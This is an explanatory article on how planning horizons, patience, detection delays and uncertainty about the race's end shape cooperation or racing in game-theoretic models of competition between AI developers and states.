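# Planning Horizons and Farsightedness in Game-Theoretic Models of Competition over Advanced AI

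## What a planning horizon means in a model of competition

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Since at least 2013, researchers have applied it to competition over advanced AI, with companies or states as the players and the speed or safety of development as the choice. Every such model includes an assumption about each player's planning horizon, which is how far into the future the player considers consequences. A player may consider only the immediate gain from its next move or everything that follows for decades, and this difference can determine whether the model ends in restraint or disaster.

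In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) identify one obstacle in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Whether that reasoning is sound depends a good deal on what the firm expects to happen next and how much it cares about what follows.

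### Two developers and one table

Take two AI developers, A and B, that each choose between careful and fast development. The table gives their payoffs in points, A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by being fast, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is fast, so fast *strictly dominates* careful. B has the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get credit for discovering it in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997); Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners.

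A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be a good outcome. Both developers going fast is an equilibrium, because one that switched to careful would see its payoff drop from 1 to 0. If both are careful, either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by going fast, so that is not an equilibrium.

Current research on AI races uses games of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a race in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Unsafe strictly dominates Safe within a round, but each Unsafe choice raises the company's chance of losing all its earnings when the race ends. A player that considers only the current round therefore has no reason to choose Safe.

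When the developers meet more than once, each needs a plan for every situation that might arise, and Nash equilibrium is too weak a test of such plans. Suppose they play the game in the table twice, and A plans to be fast both times. B plans to be fast in round one, and to be careful in round two only if it was careful in round one. Neither can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if B had been careful in round one, its plan would have it be careful again in the last round, where being fast always gives B a higher payoff. This flaw does no harm only because B is fast in round one, so the situation never arises.

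A *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1975, excludes plans like B's. It is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching strategies after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce. This stricter test matters for agreements between rivals because they depend on threats ("if you speed up, so will we"), and a threat is credible only if the player would want to carry it out when the time came.

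When the players know which round is last, one can find such equilibria by *backward induction*, which means solving the game from its last move to its first. In round two, both developers go fast regardless of what happened in round one. Since nothing they do in round one can change that, they go fast in round one too. The same argument applies to any known number of rounds.

### Five things people call a horizon

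The word "farsighted" can refer to at least five different features of a player or its situation, and a developer can have a lot of one and almost none of another.

| Horizon | Symbol | Definition | Farsighted in one sense, myopic in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r, δ | The rate r at which a player marks down later payoffs, and the weight δ (between 0 and 1) it puts on the next period relative to this one | A family-owned lab values 2040 almost as much as today (δ near 1) but works through only its own next move (k = 1) |
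| Continuation probability | q | The chance that the interaction goes on for another round | Two firms will almost surely meet again next year (q = 0.95), but their owners want the money now (δ = 0.3) |
| Distance to a known end | N | The number of rounds left before a last round that every player can see coming | A joint programme has nine years to run (N = 9), and its director assumes that nobody would respond to a breach (F = 0) |
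| Lookahead depth | k | The number of future moves a player works through before choosing | A planning program searches twenty moves deep (k = 20) and gives the later results almost no weight (δ near 0) |
| Anticipated reactions | F | Whether a player judges a breach of an agreement by its immediate result (F = 0) or by where things settle after others have reacted (F = 1) | A government foresees that rivals would follow it out of a treaty (F = 1), but expects to lose office before they do (q near 0) |

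(METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also publishes a "time horizon", but that is a measure of the length of task a system can complete and belongs in none of these rows.)

The discount factor δ and the continuation probability q are easy to confuse because they play the same role in the algebra. A payoff t rounds away has a weight of (δq)<sup>t</sup> today. A perfectly patient player who expects the game to stop with probability 0.2 after each round (δ = 1, q = 0.8) therefore values the future exactly as a player with δ = 0.8 does in a game that never stops. John Nash made this point in his comments on Flood and Dresher's work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice between the two readings makes little mathematical difference. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses this equivalence. Its race lasts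 at least five rounds and then ends with probability p = 0.2 after each round, so the analysis sets δ = 1 − p = 0.8.

δ and q measure different things, even though the algebra treats them alike. More patient shareholders would raise δ, but they would not raise q if the firm is about to run out of cash. A single δ also hides how the expected number of remaining rounds changes under that experiment's stopping rule. The expected length is nine rounds, so a player in round one expects eight more. That number falls to four by round five and stays there however long the race continues.

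A game with a known end can have different equilibria from one with a random end, even when the expected length is the same. Suppose two developers play the game in the payoff table for exactly nine rounds, and both know the number. By backward induction, fast development in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the game instead ends at random, after nine rounds on average, there is no known last round to reason back from, and mutual care can be an equilibrium provided the players put enough weight on later rounds. So knowing that developers expect to compete for nine years is not enough to predict their behavior.

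Lookahead depth (k) is how far ahead a player reasons, while the discount factor (δ) is how much it values later payoffs. A small k and a small δ can have opposite effects on cooperation. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. Backward induction implies that both should defect in every round, but they did not. Nash suggested as one explanation that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. If he was right, a small k helped the players cooperate, because neither worked through the reasoning that makes cooperation collapse. A small δ would have made cooperation harder. Both kinds of player could be called "short-sighted", so asking whether short-sightedness causes races combines two questions that may have opposite answers.

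The remaining sense, F, comes from the study of which agreements last. In the table, both developers get 3 when both are careful. A developer with F = 0 sees that leaving the agreement yields 5, so it leaves. One with F = 1 foresees that the other will then speed up too and both will end at 1, so it stays. Game theorists call an outcome *farsightedly stable* if no group would leave it after foreseeing the further moves its departure would set off. The calculation overlaps with lookahead at k = 2, but the usual definition compares only the starting point with the final outcome and ignores the 5 points the deserter collects on the way. A player with deep lookahead and a low δ would count those 5 points and might well leave to get them.

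### Expected disaster as impatience

AI models add a complication that most textbook games lack, since the game may end because something terrible happens. The standard way to describe this is a *hazard rate* λ, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ is constant, the chance of getting to time t without a disaster is $e^{-\lambda t}$. A player with discount rate r already multiplies payoffs at time t by $e^{-rt}$. Multiply the two and the exponents add, so that a steady profit of π per year, which stops for good at the disaster, is worth

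$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,\pi\,dt=\frac{\pi}{r+\lambda}.$$

The hazard rate adds to the discount rate, so it has the same effect as more impatience. With r = 5% a year and no hazard, the stream is worth 20 years of profit. With a hazard of 10% a year, it is worth under 7, the same as for a player who faces no hazard and has a discount rate of 15%. An observer who saw only the players' choices could not tell the two apart. Fudenberg and Koh use a more general version, in which a payoff at time t has weight $e^{-rt-\Lambda_t}$, where Λ<sub>t</sub> is the hazard accumulated up to then. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, Λ<sub>t</sub> is λt.

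The equivalence holds under two conditions. First, the disaster must end the player's payoffs without causing any further loss. If it also causes a loss of C, the value becomes (π − λC)/(r + λ), which no adjustment of the discount rate alone can reproduce for every π and C. Second, the hazard must be outside the player's control. A firm that expects ruin whatever it does has good reason to favour immediate gains, but a firm whose own speed creates the hazard can extend its expected future by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, and a higher hazard favours pacing over racing.

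### What a single payoff hides

Many models of AI competition contain no r, q, N or k. The players each choose once, and the outcome gives each of them a single payoff. One example is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits with first formalising the "race to the bottom". In this model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

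Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety settles at one half, and the chance of disaster is also one half. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises to two in three under the model's formulas if the teams know each other's capabilities.

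The payoff of 1 for success can stand for centuries of benefit, already added up, so it would be a mistake to call these teams myopic. But the model has no way for one team's choice to affect what another does later. Alongside the mathematics, Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team trims its safety a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. A team in that description looks only at the others' present safety levels. The model cannot show whether a team that foresaw where the ratchet leads would make the first cut, and a footnote lists a dynamic process among the refinements left out. The paper also suggests agreements to move teams away from the equilibrium, but because the model has only a single move, there is no later chance to punish a breach.

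The 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also gives each player a single move but changes the payoffs. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe, whoever caused it. C may exceed 1, so losing control can do more harm than a safe win does good. Different parameter values produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, which requires a gap in capability, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

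The paper treats C as given, but C compares two streams of consequences over time, so its value depends on a discount rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes all (W = 1), and technological uncertainty is at the paper's lower setting (σ = 0.1). The formulas then give Preemption for C below about 1.6, Trust for C between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. Suppose also that supremacy brings one unit of benefit a year for ten years, while a catastrophe destroys one unit a year forever. At a discount rate r, the ratio of the loss to the gain is $C = 1/(1-e^{-10r})$.

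| Discount rate r | Implied C | World |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | Preemption |
| 5% | 2.5 | Trust |
| 1% | 10.5 | Safe Harmony |

The technology and the danger are the same in all three rows. Only the states' patience differs, and increasing it is enough to turn a certain race into a certain pause. An unrelated hazard has the opposite effect. A state with r = 1% moves to the middle row if it also expects a 4% chance each year that some other disaster will wipe out both streams. Two analysts may therefore disagree about C even if they agree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

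Even with C fixed at the right value, a game with a single move oversimplifies a pause. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt, but in their model it has no length, and neither state can see whether the other has paused before making its own choice. When both pause, one of them still goes on to win, safely. As future work, they propose a dynamic version with a sequence of moves and a chance of success that grows over time. They expect that pausing would then be rational until the marginal gain from further safety falls below the marginal gain from getting ahead of the rival. This is a conjecture, and the present model cannot be used to work out when a pause would end.

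## Patience and the threat of retaliation

Suppose developers A and B play the game in the payoff table every year, with no known last year. Mutual care can then be an equilibrium if both put enough weight on later years, and the payoffs determine how much is enough.

### How patient the developers must be

Game theorists label the four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma T, R, P and S. In the payoff table, T (temptation) is the 5 a player gets for being fast against a careful rival, R (reward) is the 3 each gets when both are careful, P (punishment) is the 1 each gets when both are fast, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is the 0 a player gets for being careful against a fast rival.

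Suppose B follows *grim trigger*. It is careful until someone goes fast, and from then on it is fast for good. If A is always careful, it gets R every year. The weights on successive years are 1, δ, δ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − δ), so A's total is R/(1 − δ). If A instead goes fast, it gets T once. B is fast in every later year, A's best reply is to be fast too, and A gets P from then on. Staying careful is at least as good if

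$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}=\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

A breach gains A 2 points now but loses it 2 points in every later year. At δ = 0.5, those later losses are worth exactly 2 points today. The timing of the breach makes no difference, because A faces the same future payoffs whichever year it chooses.

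The threat is also credible. Once both developers are set on being fast forever, neither can gain by being careful alone, so the plan is subgame perfect. A harsher threat would not help, since A can always secure 1 point a year by being fast.

If the contest may end after any round, the agreement holds only if the discount factor δ multiplied by the probability q of another round is at least 0.5. For two firms that will almost surely meet again (q = 0.95) but whose owners put little weight on future profits (δ = 0.3), the product is only 0.285, so their agreement collapses.

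### What the folk theorem leaves open

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the same kind of threat for a much wider class of games. If an outcome gives every player more than an equilibrium of the single game does, sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome by threatening to revert to the equilibrium permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. Their proof covers all two-player games, and games with more players under a condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. Results like these are called folk theorems. In the prisoner's dilemma,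 Fudenberg and Maskin's version adds nothing to Friedman's, because the minimax payoff and the equilibrium payoff are both 1.

A folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, not which will occur. It is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for both developers to always be fast, however patient they are, because a developer that expects its rival to be fast regardless has no reason to be careful. Other equilibria are lopsided. For example, B could be careful every year while A is fast every second year, which gives A an average payoff of 4 and B 1.5. A sufficiently patient B would accept this because the alternative is an average of 1. Patient rivals may therefore all want restraint but disagree about who should exercise it.

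*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports that critics fault the theory for this lack of sharp predictions, and that Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called it "somewhat disappointing". Even a known last round does not necessarily narrow the range of possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin show that if the game is long enough, a small chance that a player is "irrational" can defeat backward induction and bring back any outcome in that range, depending on the kind of irrationality assumed.

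### When neither trusts the other

The threshold of 0.5 takes it for granted that A is certain B will reciprocate. Rivals in an AI race are unlikely to have that certainty. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, supposes instead that A thinks B follows grim trigger with probability p and is always fast with probability 1 − p. If A starts out careful and B turns out to be always fast, A gets S instead of P in the first year, and both are fast thereafter. Weighing that loss against the gain from lasting cooperation gives

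$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{p\,(T-R-P+S)+P-S}{p\,(T-2P+S)+P-S},$$

which comes to (1 + p)/(1 + 3p) with the numbers in the payoff table.

| A's confidence that B will reciprocate (p) | Lowest δ at which A starts out careful |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.85 |

At even odds the formula reduces to (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), or 0.6 here. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived this stricter threshold from axioms about which equilibrium players should select. At discount factors between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual care is an equilibrium, but a developer that gives its rival even odds of being careful would not risk a careful first move. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) found that over a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, cooperation is an equilibrium but is riskier than non-cooperation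 by this test.

The stricter, even-odds threshold also depends on S, the payoff from being the only careful developer, which does not appear in the standard formula. Suppose a developer that is left behind loses 5 points instead of getting 0. The ordinary threshold is still 0.5, but the even-odds threshold rises to 0.8. A government that regards second place as a national disaster may therefore refuse an agreement that counts as safe under the standard formula, even if the government is not impatient.

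Andres argues that communication before play raises p, but not all the way to 1, so the patience required lies between the two thresholds. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that cooperation rates in the laboratory are high only where cooperation is very robust to doubt about the other player.

### Breaches that take time to discover

Both thresholds assume that players detect a breach before the next round. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal blog about artificial general intelligence (AI that could replace human thinking at most tasks), questions this assumption. It points out that nuclear tests leave seismic and atmospheric traces, whereas AI development happens inside data centres and produces a file of model weights.

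The cost of a delay is easy to work out. If B needs L years to discover that A is fast, A collects T for L years before the punishment starts. Staying careful is then worthwhile if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;T\,\frac{1-\delta^{L}}{1-\delta}+\delta^{L}\frac{P}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta^{L}\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

Slow detection has the same effect as a longer round. If detection takes L rounds, the relevant discount factor is δ<sup>L</sup> instead of δ. The same substitution works for the even-odds threshold. For example, a developer might have an annual discount factor of 0.8 and receive payoffs steadily over the year.

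| Time to discover a breach | δ<sup>L</sup> | Careful if sure of the rival (0.5)? | Careful at even odds (0.6)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| 1 year | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| 2 years | 0.64 | yes | yes |
| 3 years | 0.51 | yes | no |
| 4 years | 0.41 | no | no |

The developer's preferences are the same in every row. If inspectors cut the delay from four years to one, the developer's calculation changes as much as it would if its annual discount factor rose from 0.8 to about 0.95. This is one of the better arguments for verification, because inspectors can shorten a delay far more easily than anyone can make a company's shareholders patient.

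Imperfect inspection can sustain mutual care. If inspectors catch a fast developer with probability m each year and publish their findings, the condition for mutual care in the payoff table is m ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, or 25% when δ = 0.8. False alarms are a bigger problem, because under grim trigger a single one sends two innocent developers into a permanent race. But a temporary punishment can also deter violations. With δ = 0.8 and reliable detection, two years of racing followed by a return to care reduce the violator's payoff by 2.88 points in present value, which exceeds the 2 points gained by the violation. *Prisoners' other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion in general terms, that the parties can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky.

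Verification can also make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers which kind of agreement, in a race between two major states or blocs, would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. It judges an agreement based on verification likely to be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead, though it acknowledges that such an agreement may look fragile because participants could defect suddenly. In the payoff table, a smaller lead means a lower T. If T falls from 5 to 4, the ordinary threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.33 and the even-odds threshold from 0.6 to 0.5.

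The most a government would give up for this is the difference between the value of cooperating and the value of a contested race, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause agreement between a leading and a following government. That difference is 2 points a year for each developer in the payoff table.

### A victim that can still respond

A more serious doubt is whether the victim of a breach could retaliate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the governments make their choices for one review period, an advancing programme cannot stop before the outcome, and nobody can punish a late breakout afterwards. These restrictions are partly meant to keep the game small, but they also describe a real fear. *Why AGI is not like climate change* draws a comparison with nuclear deterrence, which works because a country can absorb a first strike and still hit back. A country might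 have no equivalent ability to retaliate if its rival had already built and controlled a superintelligence.

The same algebra can accommodate this. Let w be the probability that a breach settles the contest before the victim can respond, and suppose that the winner then enjoys T every year. The condition for staying careful becomes

$$\delta\,(1-w)\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With w at 25%, the developers in the payoff table need a δ of at least 0.67 to keep the agreement. Once w reaches 50%, no δ below 1 is high enough, because being more patient makes a developer care more about a permanent victory as well as a permanent punishment.

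Much therefore depends on w and on whether the winner would actually collect T. The essay suggests reasons to doubt both. Cyberattacks, stolen models and openly released weights could prevent a winner from keeping its lead. A developer that races is also more likely to lose control of what it builds, in which case the prize may be worth little. If the expected value of T fell below R, each developer would prefer to be careful as long as the other was, even without a threat of punishment. The essay presents these as possibilities without estimating how likely they are, and adds that the players' beliefs about the prize can drive a race even if those beliefs are wrong.

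In a preliminary working paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a deal that preserves the laggard's ability to retaliate. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader reneges. Paying the laggard to stay out would not work as well, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse. In their model, such bargains can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But if both everyday AI advances and being first to transformative AI are valuable enough, a deal requires a laggard that is already close to the leader, because one that has fallen far behind has no threat of retaliation to preserve.

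The paper's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that forgo nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build these weapons but only nine have, though Stafford and Trager grant that other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies, contributed.

### Whether the victim would want to retaliate

Fudenberg and Maskin stress that those who punish must have an interest in doing so, as the developers do in the payoff table. AI may be different, since retaliating by racing adds to a danger that the retaliator shares. Suppose the risk of catastrophe lowers P from 1 to −1. A developer whose rival has gone fast now does better to stay careful and accept 0, so its threat to race forever is no longer credible. Such threats are least credible from those most convinced that a race would be ruinous. The game is no longer a prisoner's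 dilemma, and a victim would need another sanction, such as cutting off the violator's supply of chips.

Even with the original payoffs, two developers stuck at 1 point each after a breach would be tempted to start afresh, since both could then get 3. If the violator expects such an offer, the threat of a permanent race no longer deters it. The standard remedy is a punishment that benefits the victim. The violator must be careful for a year while the victim is fast, and then both return to care. The victim gets 5 in that year, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. In the payoff table this works if δ is at least 2/3, which is more patience than grim trigger requires. An AI company that broke the agreement would have to stand still while its rival caught up, and it would be unlikely to agree to that if its lead had become decisive.

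### Stakes that come in steps

These calculations assume that the same game is repeated. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that in the most pessimistic accounts of an AI race there is only one round, because whoever finishes first locks in the advantage. Stafford and Trager criticize repeated games for a different reason, which is that the players' knowledge accumulates. A developer that was fast last year starts this year ahead, and a standard repeated game doesn't represent that lead.

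*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes AI development as an incremental process in which countries and firms regularly revise their strategies and can earn returns along the way. Each model release or large training run is an occasion to observe the rival and respond. Dividing a project into steps has the same effect as speeding up detection. If nobody checks a four-year programme until it ends, a developer with an annual discount factor of 0.8 gives the next round a weight of only 0.41. Yearly milestones raise that weight to 0.8, provided that rivals can see whether each has been met.

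Small steps help less if most of the prize comes with the last one. At δ = 0.8, a violator would lose 2 points a year to a permanent race, starting next year, and that loss is worth 8 points today. An ordinary breach gains only 2, so the threat of a race deters it. A one-time gain of more than 8 would outweigh the punishment, and if the step that offered it also ended the contest, no punishment could follow. Two developers who knew when that step was coming could reason backwards from it as they would from a known last round, so it matters that the date is uncertain. Abraham and colleagues include this uncertainty in their model by letting artificial general intelligence arrive at random in any round.

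## How near the end of the race is

Not knowing when a race will end can help developers keep an agreement. If developers A and B play the game in the payoff table once a year and know that year nine is the last, backward induction leads both to be fast every year, so each gets 9 points instead of 27.

More patience would not help, because nothing a developer does now can change what happens in year nine, even if it values that year as highly as the present one (δ = 1).

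The argument holds only if the last round has a single equilibrium. If mutual care were also an equilibrium in year nine, the developers could agree to finish carefully if both had been careful until then and fast if either had not. Each would then risk losing the careful finish by racing earlier. The argument also requires A to be sure in year one that B will reason all the way back from year nine, and that B expects A to do the same.

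### A small doubt about the rival

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how much depends on that certainty. Suppose A thinks there is a small chance z that B is a natural reciprocator, which follows grim trigger even in the last year, and that B will otherwise be fast every year. The game lasts N years and nobody discounts. A can be fast throughout, or it can start out careful, go fast if B does, and go fast in the last year anyway. Against a reciprocator, starting out careful earns A 3N + 2 points instead of N + 4. Against a developer that is always fast, it costs A one point. A therefore starts out careful if

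$$z\,(2N-2)\;\ge\;1-z.$$

With z at 10%, six years are enough. With z at 1%, it takes 51.

This example is too pessimistic about B. A calculating B would do better to imitate a reciprocator until the end is near, because an early breach would show A that it wasn't one and would end mutual care for all the remaining years. Since A can work this out, A has even more reason to start carefully. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, the reciprocator plays tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. They proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long game, cooperation therefore lasts for most of the rounds and breaks down towards the end. In a game with only a few rounds left, the same doubt may not lead to any cooperation.

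### AGI that may arrive in any round

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In each round, each country chooses either baseline development or accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. The continuation probability, p, is the probability that AGI does not arrive in that round and the race continues. The table lists the other parameters with invented values. The letters A to F stand for payoffs here, not for developers.

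| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Payoff to the country that develops AGI first | 10 |
| B | Payoff to the other country | 2 |
| x | Chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one | 0.3 |
| c | Cost to both countries if AGI arrives while either is accelerating | 1 |
| C | Return to each in a round without AGI, if both are at baseline | 1 |
| D | The same, if both accelerate | 0.4 |
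| F | The same, for a country that accelerates alone | 1.5 |
| E | The same, for a country that stays at baseline alone | 0 |

If both countries stay at baseline, each has an even chance of being first. On average p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI, and each of them yields C, so the agreement is worth

$$\frac{A+B}{2}+\frac{p}{1-p}\,C.$$

Now suppose one country accelerates and both then accelerate for good, as under grim trigger. If AGI arrives in the round of the breach, the violator expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. If not, it collects F for that round and enters a permanent race worth (A + B)/2 − c + pD/(1 − p). Weighting these two cases by 1 − p and p, and comparing the result with the value of the agreement, gives the condition for keeping it:

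$$c+\frac{p}{1-p}(C-D)\;>\;(1-p)\left(\tfrac12-x\right)(A-B)+p\,(F-D).$$

The left side is the loss from a breach, which consists of a dangerous AGI whenever it comes and lower returns until then. The right side is the violator's gain in the round of the breach. With the values in the table, the condition becomes 1 + 0.6p/(1 − p) > 1.6 − 0.5p. Multiplying out gives 0.5p² − 1.7p + 0.6 < 0, which holds for p above 0.4.

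| p | Average rounds until AGI | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 6.60 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.50 | 6.90 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10.00 | 7.80 |

Cooperation here depends entirely on the threat of retaliation. If each country had to commit to one speed until AGI arrived, both would accelerate at every value of p, because a country that accelerates alone does better whether AGI arrives (6.6 against 6) or not (1.5 against 1). The threat is credible because a country that returned to baseline while its rival was accelerating would do worse in both cases.

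The threshold of 0.4 is specific to these numbers. Doubling the winner's payoff to 20 raises it to 0.63.

Time enters the model only through p. A and B are present values as of the day AGI arrives, but the countries value a point ten rounds away as much as a point now. Adding a discount factor δ of 0.8 per round raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.51. Impatience and a nearby end both weaken the agreement. They are interchangeable in a game that simply stops, but not in this one, because a lower δ makes the prize less valuable while a lower p brings it closer.

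The model also holds p constant, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of AGI may grow as knowledge accumulates. Suppose p is 0.9 now, but both countries know it will drop to 0.2 in ten rounds. After the drop, no threat can keep either at baseline, so both will race. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before the drop, or in any earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. A drop in p whose timing both know therefore has the same effect as a known last round. Another simplification is that accelerating affects who reaches AGI first and how dangerous it is, but not when it arrives.

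### Races in which players copy the winners

A model can also fix the length of a race without having the players reason about it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W development rounds towards a prize B, called AI supremacy. In each round the players share a smaller benefit b from their current products in proportion to their speed, and a safe player bears a cost c. An unsafe player avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds, but with probability p<sub>r</sub> it suffers a disaster and loses all its winnings. Someone may also discover its unsafe work in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

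Each player uses one of three strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, or reciprocate by starting safe and then copying the other player's previous move.

The finish is near when the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, and distant when it is much smaller. In the main example B is 10,000 and b is 4, so the two are equal at W = 2,500. Near the finish one can ignore the income from each round, which leaves these average payoffs per round, in units of B/W:

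| | Against a safe player | Against an unsafe player |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)s | (1 − p<sub>r</sub>)s/2 |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if the risk p<sub>r</sub> exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe play spreads more readily than unsafe play only if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p<sub>r</sub> above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, everyone would be better off if all were safe, yet the population becomes unsafe. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

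Reciprocity makes no difference near the finish. A reciprocator gives its rival a one-round head start, which in the model is enough to lose the whole prize. When the finish is distant, the prize hardly matters and retaliation can affect income over many rounds. In the same example without detection (s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1), reciprocators have the advantage over unsafe players when the risk is above 25%, whereas players that are always safe have it only when the risk is above 64%.

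The 25% threshold is probably too low. A reciprocator facing an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round on, but the model leaves the risk of disaster out of its payoff. Including that risk raises the threshold to 50%, which is still well below the 78% needed near the finish, so a distant finish is still an advantage.

None of these players looks ahead. In a population of 100, each player occasionally compares its average payoff with another player's and is more likely to copy that player's strategy the better that player has done. As Stafford and Trager point out in their paper on knowledge sharing, this approach doesn't model strategic choice. W is therefore the length of the race, not any player's planning horizon. Players who chose strategically could behave differently with the same payoffs. For example, near the finish, at s = 1.5, mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium once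 p<sub>r</sub> reaches 67%. At a risk of 70%, two developers that trusted each other could therefore both stay safe, whereas imitation leads to unsafe play.

Averaging payoffs over rounds also favors speed. If no disaster happens, two unsafe players split the same prize as two safe ones, but the model divides it by fewer rounds, as if both could immediately start another race. By contrast, two safe players near the finish always have higher total winnings than two unsafe ones. Han and colleagues' conclusion that unsafe development is best for everyone at risks below 33% therefore depends on using averages instead of totals.

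The results also depend on whom the players copy. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates races with only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies. Placing players on a grid, where each competes with its neighbours, changed little. On networks where a few players have very many connections, unsafe play became much less common in both short and long races.

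### When knowledge accumulates

In Stafford and Trager's model, the players do plan, and their knowledge carries over from one period to the next. In each period, two states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery by the leading state has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the race, so nobody knows in advance which discovery will end it. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

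Under the technology-sharing pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader passes on one older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The gap between them therefore stays constant until the leader wins.

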